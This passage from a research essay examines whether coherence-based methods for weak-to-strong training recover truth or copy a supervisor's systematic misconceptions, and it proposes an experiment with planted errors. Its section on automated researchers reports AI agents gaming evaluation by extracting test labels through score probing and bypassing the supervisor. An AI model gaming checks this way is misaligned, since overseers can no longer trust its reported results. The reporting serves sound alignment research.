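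One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to mislead probes on Chinchilla and the 11-billion-parameter T5. For a version of T5 that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similar result.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that this result fits two readings equally well. The unsupervised search may have found another person's beliefs, or only whether two words match. If Alice thinks a review is positive, the half of the pair that agrees with her contains "positive" twice, while the other half contains one "positive" and one "negative", so a probe that detected only matching words would give the same answers as one that tracked her opinion.

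In their third experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion but began with examples she had answered. The task was to choose which of two topics a short text was about. In the modified version, Alice was an anti-capitalist who deliberately gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would have given on these texts, although they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on both kinds of text.

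A repeated word can't explain this result, because Alice hasn't yet answered the final question. However, the prompt ended with a sentence like "Alice says 'Choice 1'". That sentence is true if Alice would say it, so a probe that predicted her answer arguably classified the sentence correctly.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three smaller models. With Mistral 7B, none of their CCS probes adopted Alice's answers about companies, even though the model often gave those answers when it answered directly, and its accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39%. They think model size is the most likely reason for the difference, because Alice's bias was not a salient feature in the smaller model's activations.

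The 2023 team also tried a dataset of statements that linked a political stance to mistaken beliefs. This would have been closer to a misinformed supervisor, but the probes were inconsistent and inaccurate, so the results didn't show that CCS had found those beliefs.

### The wording of the prompt

In their fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the instructions. A plain prompt gave a question and an answer from TruthfulQA and asked whether the answer was true. A second version added an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths, and a third attributed this instruction and the answers to a "Professor Smith". With Chinchilla, both additions improved the accuracy of the unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic with other models.

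A method that detected what a model knows should not depend on such an instruction. The result is relevant to mistaken supervisors because a reminder to avoid myths may make the facts more salient than the myths. But the accuracy figures don't show whether the probes had learned the myths under the plain prompt or had learned nothing useful.

### Removing the distraction

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe, using a method called cluster normalisation. They first average the activations of the two halves of each pair. This cancels whatever differs between the halves, including which half is true, and leaves what they share, such as the word "Banana". They then group pairs with similar averages and do the usual subtraction within each group.

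In a group that contains only "Banana" prompts, every "positive" prompt scores 1 on the misleading combination, so subtracting the average removes it. Truth remains because "positive" is right for some of the reviews in the group and wrong for others.

The method helped considerably with random words and gave mixed results with Alice's stated opinion. These are average accuracies on the reviews for Mistral 7B:

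| Distraction | Probe | Usual subtraction | Cluster normalisation | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Cluster normalisation did not correct for the effect of prompt wording. On CommonClaim, a dataset with many statements designed to exploit misconceptions, CCS averaged 66% with the plain prompt and 76% with the professor prompt. Cluster normalisation changed neither figure by more than a percentage point.

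Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a simulated person. The averaging step may be why. Alice's stated opinion appears in both halves of a pair, so it remains in the average and can define a group. But someone's belief about the statement reverses between the halves, just as truth does. If a supervisor believes that the bowling ball lands first, "yes" fits that belief and "no" contradicts it. The belief would cancel out in the average and not affect the grouping, so the method would preserve it along with the truth.

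### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In the experiments with Alice, the false answer came from the prompt. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) instead trained models to give false answers. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models that, like those in the VINC tests, answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum only if the first digit of the result is one too high, so he rejects 25 + 31 = 56 and accepts 25 + 31 = 66. He also takes the most populous city in a region to be its capital.

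The researchers trained probes on prompts that named Alice, then tested them on prompts that named Bob. They scored each probe on how well it ranked true statements above false ones, using a scale where a probe that had learned Bob's answers would score 0% and one that had learned Alice's would score 100%. The best method, logistic regression on labelled contrast pairs, scored 89%, or 75% when it was trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. So the models still represented the correct answers when they were giving Bob's wrong ones.

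Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while some probes on later layers reproduced whatever the model was about to output.

The unsupervised probes also recovered some of the truth, but they did much worse when the training data included Bob's prompts:

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions from both characters |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | Not tested |
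| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA | 54% | 36% |

The percentages are shares of the gap closed on Bob's hard questions. The second column shows how researchers would want to use an unsupervised method, since they could train it on every question without knowing which answers to trust. Training only on Alice's easy questions is a form of supervision, because someone has to know that the model answers truthfully there. One possible reason for the drop is that the method can learn Bob's rules instead of truth once his prompts are in the training data.

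Prompt wording also mattered here. With Mistral 7B, CCS trained on Alice's easy questions closed 67% of the gap when every question used the same template, but none of it when the researchers mixed ten or more templates. Ending each of the varied prompts with the same question about factual correctness raised the figure to 52%.

Bob resembles a mistaken supervisor more than a random word does, but the experiment makes the truth easier to find than it might be in practice. The models were trained on correct labels for Alice and wrong labels for Bob, so they needed to keep both sets of answers available. A weak-to-strong student is trained only on the supervisor's labels, so it doesn't need to keep its own answers separate. Also, some prompts are about whether Bob "thinks" a city is a capital, and a model can answer those with Bob's mistake without treating the mistake as true.

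### The 2026 stress tests

The most extensive recent evidence comes from Canavan and colleagues, who published a set of stress tests in February 2026. They mostly used the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1. None of the methods they compared could use labels for the target task or information about the rival feature:

- prompts with no examples, or with randomly labelled ones
- bootstrapping
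- CCS and PCA probes
- a probe trained on correct labels for an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers
- several combined and ensemble methods

Their first dataset used GSM8K problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model had to judge which was correct, after the researchers had chosen one of the two at random and changed the prompt to make it stand out:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
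|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the chosen solution's answer | Fell by over 10 points |
| The chosen solution has extra or altered punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points |
| The chosen solution is in the past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion does the most damage because it is the most salient of these features. This is plausible, but they infer salience from the results instead of measuring it separately. Unlike the other features, the professor's answer is also evidence about which answer is correct. In ordinary text, a professor who states the answer to a school maths problem is usually right, so a model that can't check the working has some reason to defer. Deferring does badly in this test because the professor is right only half the time.

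Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA on the professor problems, although it had helped CCS with Alice's stated opinion.

The second dataset, LIAR, is a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website. It has uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning, so it needed no artificial feature. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the labels for political leaning better than those for correctness. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the same was true of every method except ensembles of PCA probes.

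This is the most worrying result for weak supervision, because political leaning occurs naturally in the statements and the prompt explicitly specified something else. Part of the problem may be that an 8-billion-parameter model lacks the information needed to classify many of the statements by accuracy, so it may classify them by political leaning instead.

The problem also occurs outside factual questions, in a third dataset of comments from news sites with separate labels for toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the correct ones, or better. People can judge both properties from the text, so missing knowledge is a less likely explanation here than for LIAR.

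### Unbalanced data and questions with no factual answer

Benchmarks usually contain equal numbers of true and false claims, but nobody would know the balance for questions that people can't check. In principle, an unbalanced set should cause problems for probes. If every solution in the training set is wrong, the ending ("True" or "False") completely determines whether the claim is correct. Subtracting the average activation for each ending should then remove information about truth along with information about the word.

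Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. When all the solutions were correct, CCS and PCA did significantly worse than with a balanced set, as expected. When all of them were wrong, the probes did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it. The result suggests that the standard account of what the subtraction removes is incomplete.

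They also tested whether the methods could recognise questions that have no factual answer. They mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about how things ought to be, using the 70-billion-parameter model. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in between. To measure this, they calculated

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(X)},$$

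where $G$ is the set of scores for maths and $X$ is an equal mixture of the maths and political scores. The result is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and it approaches 100% if the political scores are all close to the maths average.

No method without labels for the task reached 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions well. If the political and maths scores have the same average, a figure below 60% means that the spread of the political scores is more than 80% of the spread of the maths scores. The methods were therefore about as confident on political values as on arithmetic.

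In a post about the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report that some unsupervised methods learned to separate maths from politics, a distinction that is consistent but unrelated to correctness. They also report that bootstrapping ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

The bootstrapping result supports the view that coherence selects whatever pretraining makes likely. When Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to recover the opinions of Democrats or Republicans, they named the group in the prompt. In the bootstrapping experiment, the prompt named no group and there was no factual answer, yet the method settled on one outlook and labelled it correct. A supervisor who checked only whether the labels were consistent would not detect this problem.

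### When the intended answer is not salient

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a poem comparison task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The intended concept wasn't salient at all, and ICM did no better than chance. The researchers deliberately made the task impossible by asking in the prompt only which poem was better.

ICM would not copy a mistake that only the supervisor makes, but it would also miss an unusual standard that the supervisor was right to apply. It is more likely to reproduce a common misconception, because the misconception appears many times in the model's training data.

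The poem test doesn't show what ICM would do when a rival feature is more salient than truth, and no published study seems to have run ICM on prompts like those with Alice or the professor. Mutual predictability may not rule out such rivals. If the first 20 labels all agree with the professor, a model can easily predict that the next one will too. Labels that follow the professor also satisfy the consistency rule, because swapping the two solutions reverses the label. They could therefore score well on both parts of ICM's objective.

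### How a mistaken supervisor compares

Like a supervisor's beliefs, Alice's opinions and Bob's rules can satisfy the negation rule while giving wrong answers. The experiments show that unsupervised methods can learn these opinions or rules instead of the truth, even when the model's activations contain the correct answer. But they differ from a real supervisor's beliefs in several ways.

Most of the rival features were uncorrelated with the truth. A method that chose one of them scored about 50%, so the researchers could see at once that it had failed. A supervisor's beliefs, by contrast, are usually right. In the falling-objects example, the supervisor mislabels 100 of 1,000 questions, so a search that recovered the supervisor's beliefs exactly would still be 90% accurate. That could look like a success unless someone measured accuracy separately on the 100 mislabelled questions, which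 would require correct labels.

Alice and the professor also appear in the prompt, so a researcher who noticed them could delete the sentence that mentions them, but a misconception learned in pretraining can't be removed this way. In the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, students recovered almost none of the performance gap when the prompt contained the supervisor's verdict, but including the verdict also made copying unusually easy. These experiments don't measure whether a misconception learned in pretraining is more or less salient than an opinion stated in the prompt.

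The tests also lack weak labels, which could change the result in either direction. Weak labels would penalise a student for tracking a random word or a political leaning, because such a feature would match only about half of the labels. But they would also reward the student for learning the supervisor's mistakes, which the training of the unsupervised probes did not do.

Finally, the probing and prompting methods did not change the models' weights during the experiment. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, which they list as a limitation. Fine-tuning can change which features are salient. In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that training on weak labels made the correct answers easier to extract with a supervised probe, so a fine-tuned student might be less affected by some of these rival features than the base models were.

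## Whether labels can settle which coherent answer is learned

None of the methods in those stress tests could use labels for the hard task, so such labels are the obvious remedy. If a coherence search leaves only a few consistent sets of answers, a few bits of information are enough to choose among them, but it is difficult to find labels that contain the right information.

Suppose a search over physics questions has found four candidates: the truth, the exact opposite of the truth, the supervisor's beliefs (including the misconception that heavy objects fall faster), and an unrelated feature, such as whether the question mentions a famous scientist. Three kinds of labels could help to choose:

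| Labels | Can rule out | Can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's labels on the hard questions | The unrelated feature and the opposite of the truth | The supervisor's beliefs, which fit these labels best |
| Trusted labels on easier questions | Any candidate that fails on the easy questions | The supervisor's beliefs, if the supervisor gets the easy questions right |
| A few trusted labels on the hard questions | Any candidate that gets those particular questions wrong | A candidate that is wrong only on other questions |

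### The supervisor's own labels

A student can treat weak labels as evidence about the person who wrote them. In an invented example, the student considers two kinds of labeller, one who knows the truth and one who shares the misconception, and assumes that both slip at random on 5% of questions. A label on a question about pendulums doesn't distinguish them, because both would usually give the same answer. But the second labeller is 19 times as likely as the first to give a mistaken label about falling objects (0.95 compared with 0.05). Even if the student initially considers the first labeller 1,000 times as likely, three such labels make the second more likely, because $19^3$ is 6,859.

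The student's inference is correct, but training then rewards it for answering as the supervisor would.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* explains why the strong model's own knowledge generally fails to cancel out the supervisor's errors. In the paper's mathematical model, a language model can answer in several ways, called concepts, such as different personas. The untrained strong model answers well within each concept but uses the wrong mixture of them. The weak supervisor's labels come from the right mixture, but its answers within each concept are poor, so both sources are biased.

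In the simplest case, suppose the strong model's answers are off by $a$ on average and the weak labels by $b$. A student that gives the strong model's answers a weight of $\eta$ is off by

$$\eta a + (1-\eta) b.$$

If $a = 2$ and $b = 4$, every mixture is off by between 2 and 4. If $a = 2$ and $b = -1$, a weight of one third on $a$ cancels the error exactly, but finding that weight requires knowing both biases, and therefore the truth. When a supervisor's misconception is also common in the pretraining text, the two biases probably have the same sign, in which case no weighting cancels them.

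Label refinement is meant to improve on the weak labels by having the strong model read some weakly labelled examples, infer which concept they illustrate and write new labels. According to the analysis, this also leaves an error, because the model keeps giving some weight to the wrong concepts unless the weak examples rule them out completely.

A small experiment illustrates the difference. It used answers from smaller models to teach GPT-4o-mini a particular persona. Training directly on those answers made GPT-4o-mini less accurate. Refinement preserved its accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. A third method did well on both accuracy and persona transfer. It sorted GPT-4o-mini's own answers into clusters and fine-tuned the model only on the cluster closest to the smaller models' answers.

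The third method uses weak labels only to choose among candidates that the strong model supplies, which is close to what Burns proposed in 2022. Its theory assumes that the weak labels are closer to the right concept than to any other, but a systematic error can break this assumption. For example, if the supervisor thinks heavy objects fall faster, and the strong model can also produce the answers of someone who believes this, the supervisor's labels will be closest to those answers.

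*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* reports more encouraging results for biased supervisors. It studies a supervisor trained on data in which a minority group was rare, such as water birds photographed on land. In its mathematical model, a student with enough weak labels always beats this supervisor if the minority group is equally rare in the student's data. If the group's share differs between the two datasets, the student's gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can disappear even with unlimited labels. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved results across ten supervisor–student pairs, without any trusted labels.

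But the supervisor in this theory can represent the right answer, and errs only because it had too little data to find that answer. A settled misconception is harder to correct. If the student's most confident answers also include the misconception, retraining on them would reinforce it.

### Trusted labels on easier questions

People can often label easy questions correctly even when they can't judge hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, in *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised*, describe one way to use such labels. An unsupervised method finds candidate features in the hard questions, and the labels on the easy questions identify the truthful one.

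They tested this with probes, using number comparisons as the easy task. One probe minimised the CCS loss on the hard questions plus a supervised loss on the easy ones:

$$L = L_{\text{CCS}}(\text{hard}) + \lambda\,\text{CE}(\text{easy}).$$

They also built ensembles, which add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes. The probes were either random directions in the activations or the main directions found by PCA. In one type of ensemble, the weights came from consensus. Each new probe got a weight of 1 if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. In the other type, the weights came from the easy labels. A probe's weight was proportional to

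$$e^{(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)/0.1},$$

where AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one on the easy task. A probe that scores 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one that scores 0.6.

On the political statements, every method except ensembles of PCA probes followed political leaning instead of correctness, including the combined probe, despite its easy labels. Neither idea reliably helped with the news comments or the questions about political values. Canavan and colleagues conclude that both ideas sometimes help but solve none of the problems reliably.

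One result suggests that adding a consistency loss can make a probe worse. The task was to detect malicious sequences of computer commands when the available training data was 99% or 100% safe. With a 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on the number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87. No other method exceeded 0.75, including the probe that combined the comparisons with the CCS loss. The lack of malicious examples did not affect the number comparisons, but the CCS loss depends on the hard data. The success of the number comparisons also depends on the model, since on their own they reached only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

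Easy labels could in principle rule out a probe for political leaning, because political leaning doesn't predict which of two numbers is larger. They are much less useful for ruling out a probe for the supervisor's beliefs. Someone who thinks heavy objects fall faster still knows that 84 is larger than 51, so a probe for that person's beliefs and a probe for the truth would both score perfectly on the easy task.

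It might help to choose easy questions about things that people once believed and experts have since disproved, since trusted labels exist for them. A feature that tracks popular belief would get these questions wrong, so training on them might teach the student to prefer facts to popular belief in general. But the student could instead learn only that those particular beliefs are false, and keep other popular beliefs that nobody has corrected.

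Trusted labels can also help identify which weak labels to use. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether the supervisor's answer was correct from its internal activations. The student then learned only from the answers predicted to be most reliable. They trained this filter on one general-knowledge benchmark and applied it to five others. In one set of tests, 98% of the labels it kept were correct. Across eight supervisor–student pairs, the student did about as well as one trained on ground-truth labels in five and significantly better in one.

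The filter was less accurate on harder material. When it was trained on the MATH benchmark and applied to the more difficult Omni-MATH, only 69% of the labels it kept were correct. Students trained with the filter still recovered about 89–93% of the improvement that ground-truth labels gave, compared with 73–85% without it. The filter also worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

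This method suits a supervisor that has some internal sign of its own mistakes. A supervisor that fully accepts a misconception may show no such sign, because it processes the mistaken answer the same way as a correct one. Researchers also have no activations to read from human supervisors. But if a filter did work on the falling-object labels, it would remove them rather than try to correct them, and the student could then rely on its own knowledge.

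### A few trusted labels on the hard questions

Correct labels on the hard questions can directly distinguish the truth from the supervisor's beliefs, provided that some of the questions involve the misconception. Such labels are scarce by assumption in weak-to-strong training, but some may still be available, because an expensive experiment or a long investigation can settle some questions that a supervisor can't answer by inspection.

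Li and Cai work out how many correct labels are needed for a related decision: how much weight a student should give to each of several supervisors. In the two worlds they constructed to look identical without correct labels, the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one and the reverse in the other. The number of correct labels needed to tell such worlds apart depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student. With two supervisors there is at most one such difference. The proof covers linear students, but it supports the general hope that a few correct labels help a lot once there are few candidates.

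Randomly chosen labels can easily miss the misconception. If it affects 10% of questions, four random labels have a 34% chance of including at least one affected question, and a 95% chance requires 29 labels. If it affects 1% of questions, a 95% chance requires about 300 labels.

Mahbub and colleagues tried to choose the labels more carefully. They tested their method of fixing the answer to ICM's least predictable question and rerunning the search on the three countries where ICM had been least accurate, and compared two other ways to choose the question. Active learning chose one on which the model that makes the final predictions had low confidence, and random selection chose any question. These are the accuracies on separate test questions:

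| Country | Least predictable label | Active learning | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 70% | 37% | 42% |
| Britain | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |

Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 percentage points with only four human labels. The researchers divided the data into four parts and fixed one answer in each, so each run used only one label. A single correct answer seems to have moved the search from one coherent set of labels to a very different one.

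However, the comparison covers only three countries with one random seed. The researchers chose those countries because their initial results were poor, so some improvement on a second run would be unsurprising. But Nigeria's accuracy stayed low when the other two methods chose the question. The researchers found no statistically significant changes for the remaining countries. Random selection also produced more accurate labels than their method for Indonesia (81% compared with 75%), although those labels were less useful on the test questions.

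Coherence scores fell after the researchers fixed the human answers, while test accuracy rose. The original search had therefore found labels that were more coherent but less useful, which counts against the view that maximising coherence is enough.

This way of choosing questions could fail if the supervisor is mistaken. A widely shared misconception fits well with the model's other labels, so the labels for questions about it would be highly predictable and the method would not select those questions. Random selection would include some of them by chance. The test also used correct survey answers, which a weak supervisor might not supply.

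### What the automated researchers found

The largest recent gains in weak-to-strong training came from AI agents. Wen and colleagues assigned nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to train a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, using labels from a Qwen model with half a billion. Each agent had its own workspace and a different starting suggestion, and the agents shared findings and code.

The agents took five days, or 800 hours of combined work, to raise the gap recovered on chat preferences from the human researchers' 23% to 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The study describes five of their methods in detail, and four use some form of agreement among the strong model's answers or representations:

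| Method | Gap recovered | How it uses agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 93% | Rewards the student for confident preferences that don't depend on the order of the replies |
| EM posterior | 78% | Checks whether the strong model's preference is stable across prompt wordings and orders |
| Overlap density | 75% | Keeps weak labels that are predictable from the labels of similar examples |
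| MDL curriculum | 68% | Doesn't use it, and starts with the labels the supervisor is most confident in |
| Epiplexity | 62% | Replaces each weak label with the prediction of a student trained on other examples |

So combining weak labels with coherence can work well, at least on this dataset. But the methods use coherence differently, and some would probably preserve a misconception. The clearest case is overlap density, which represents each example by the strong model's activations, then checks whether a simple classifier trained on other examples can predict its weak label and whether the nearest examples have the same label. A randomly wrong label usually fails both tests. Labels based on a misconception about falling objects would pass, because the supervisor has labelled all the similar questions with the same mistake. If the supervisor happened to answer one of those questions correctly,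 the correct label would look like the error.

The researchers also tried two of the agents' best methods on new tasks, allowing changes only to their settings. Anthropic reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on checking maths solutions and 47% on checking code. The other recovered 75% on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's ability without training, which was much weaker on code.

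The unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4 used EM posterior. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, even though some of their other methods recovered more of the gap.

The agents' unlimited access to test scores is another reason for caution. Some agents worked out test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. On maths, one agent ignored the supervisor and chose the most common answer to each problem. Agents working on code ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught and concluded that future work should test the agents' ideas on completely separate datasets.

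A PGR of 97% suggests that the student overcame most of its supervisor's mistakes, presumably including some systematic ones. But the study doesn't report accuracy separately for systematic errors. As in the 2023 experiments, the supervisor was a small language model, and its mistakes probably appear less often in the student's pretraining text than a person's would.

### Planting a misconception

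An experiment could measure the effect on systematic errors directly by giving the supervisor known misconceptions. Researchers would fine-tune a small model on answers that are correct except on questions involving those misconceptions. Half of the misconceptions would be popular, such as the belief about falling objects. The other half would be invented, such as a rule that blue objects fall faster, and so rare or absent in the pretraining text.

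Each misconception must be consistent, or a constraint could succeed just by finding contradictions. The supervisor should therefore give matching answers to paraphrases, opposite answers to negations, and whatever wrong answers the misconception implies on related questions. A second supervisor would make the same number of errors at random. The student must also know the right answers, which the researchers could check by fine-tuning a copy of it on ground-truth labels. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the constraint or from the student's ignorance.

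They would then train students from the same base model on the same weak labels, in six versions:

1. The weak labels alone.
2. The weak labels and extra paraphrases and negations as training text, without a penalty for inconsistency.
3. A negation penalty.
4. A paraphrase penalty.
5. Mutual predictability, using the scalable version of ICM that Wen and colleagues published, but starting from the weak labels.
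6. All three constraints together.

The second version matters because a student might improve just from seeing more text. The researchers would choose the settings and stopping points without looking at the planted questions, since a real supervisor couldn't use them.

The main result would be accuracy on new questions that involve the planted misconceptions, reported separately from accuracy on everything else. The supervisor gets all the planted questions wrong, so the PGR on them is the student's accuracy divided by that of the copy trained on ground-truth labels. The student will tend to get questions about the same misconception all right or all wrong, so a thousand questions about one misconception would be weak evidence. Testing twenty or more separate misconceptions would be much better.

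The three views predict different effects from adding the constraints:

| View | Popular misconceptions | Invented misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence leads to truth | Corrected | Corrected |
| A supervisor's beliefs are just as coherent | Kept | Kept |
| Coherence selects what pretraining makes likely | Often kept | Mostly corrected |

Under the third view, some popular misconceptions may not survive, because the pretraining text may contain the correction more often than the mistake. Researchers could test this by measuring how much probability the student gives to the mistaken answers as a set before any fine-tuning, then checking whether that predicts which misconceptions remain afterwards.

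The six versions could then be repeated with one, four and sixteen trusted labels per misconception, each giving the correct answer to a question. This would show whether a constraint leads the student to apply a correction to related questions, or whether the student learns only the answers it was given.
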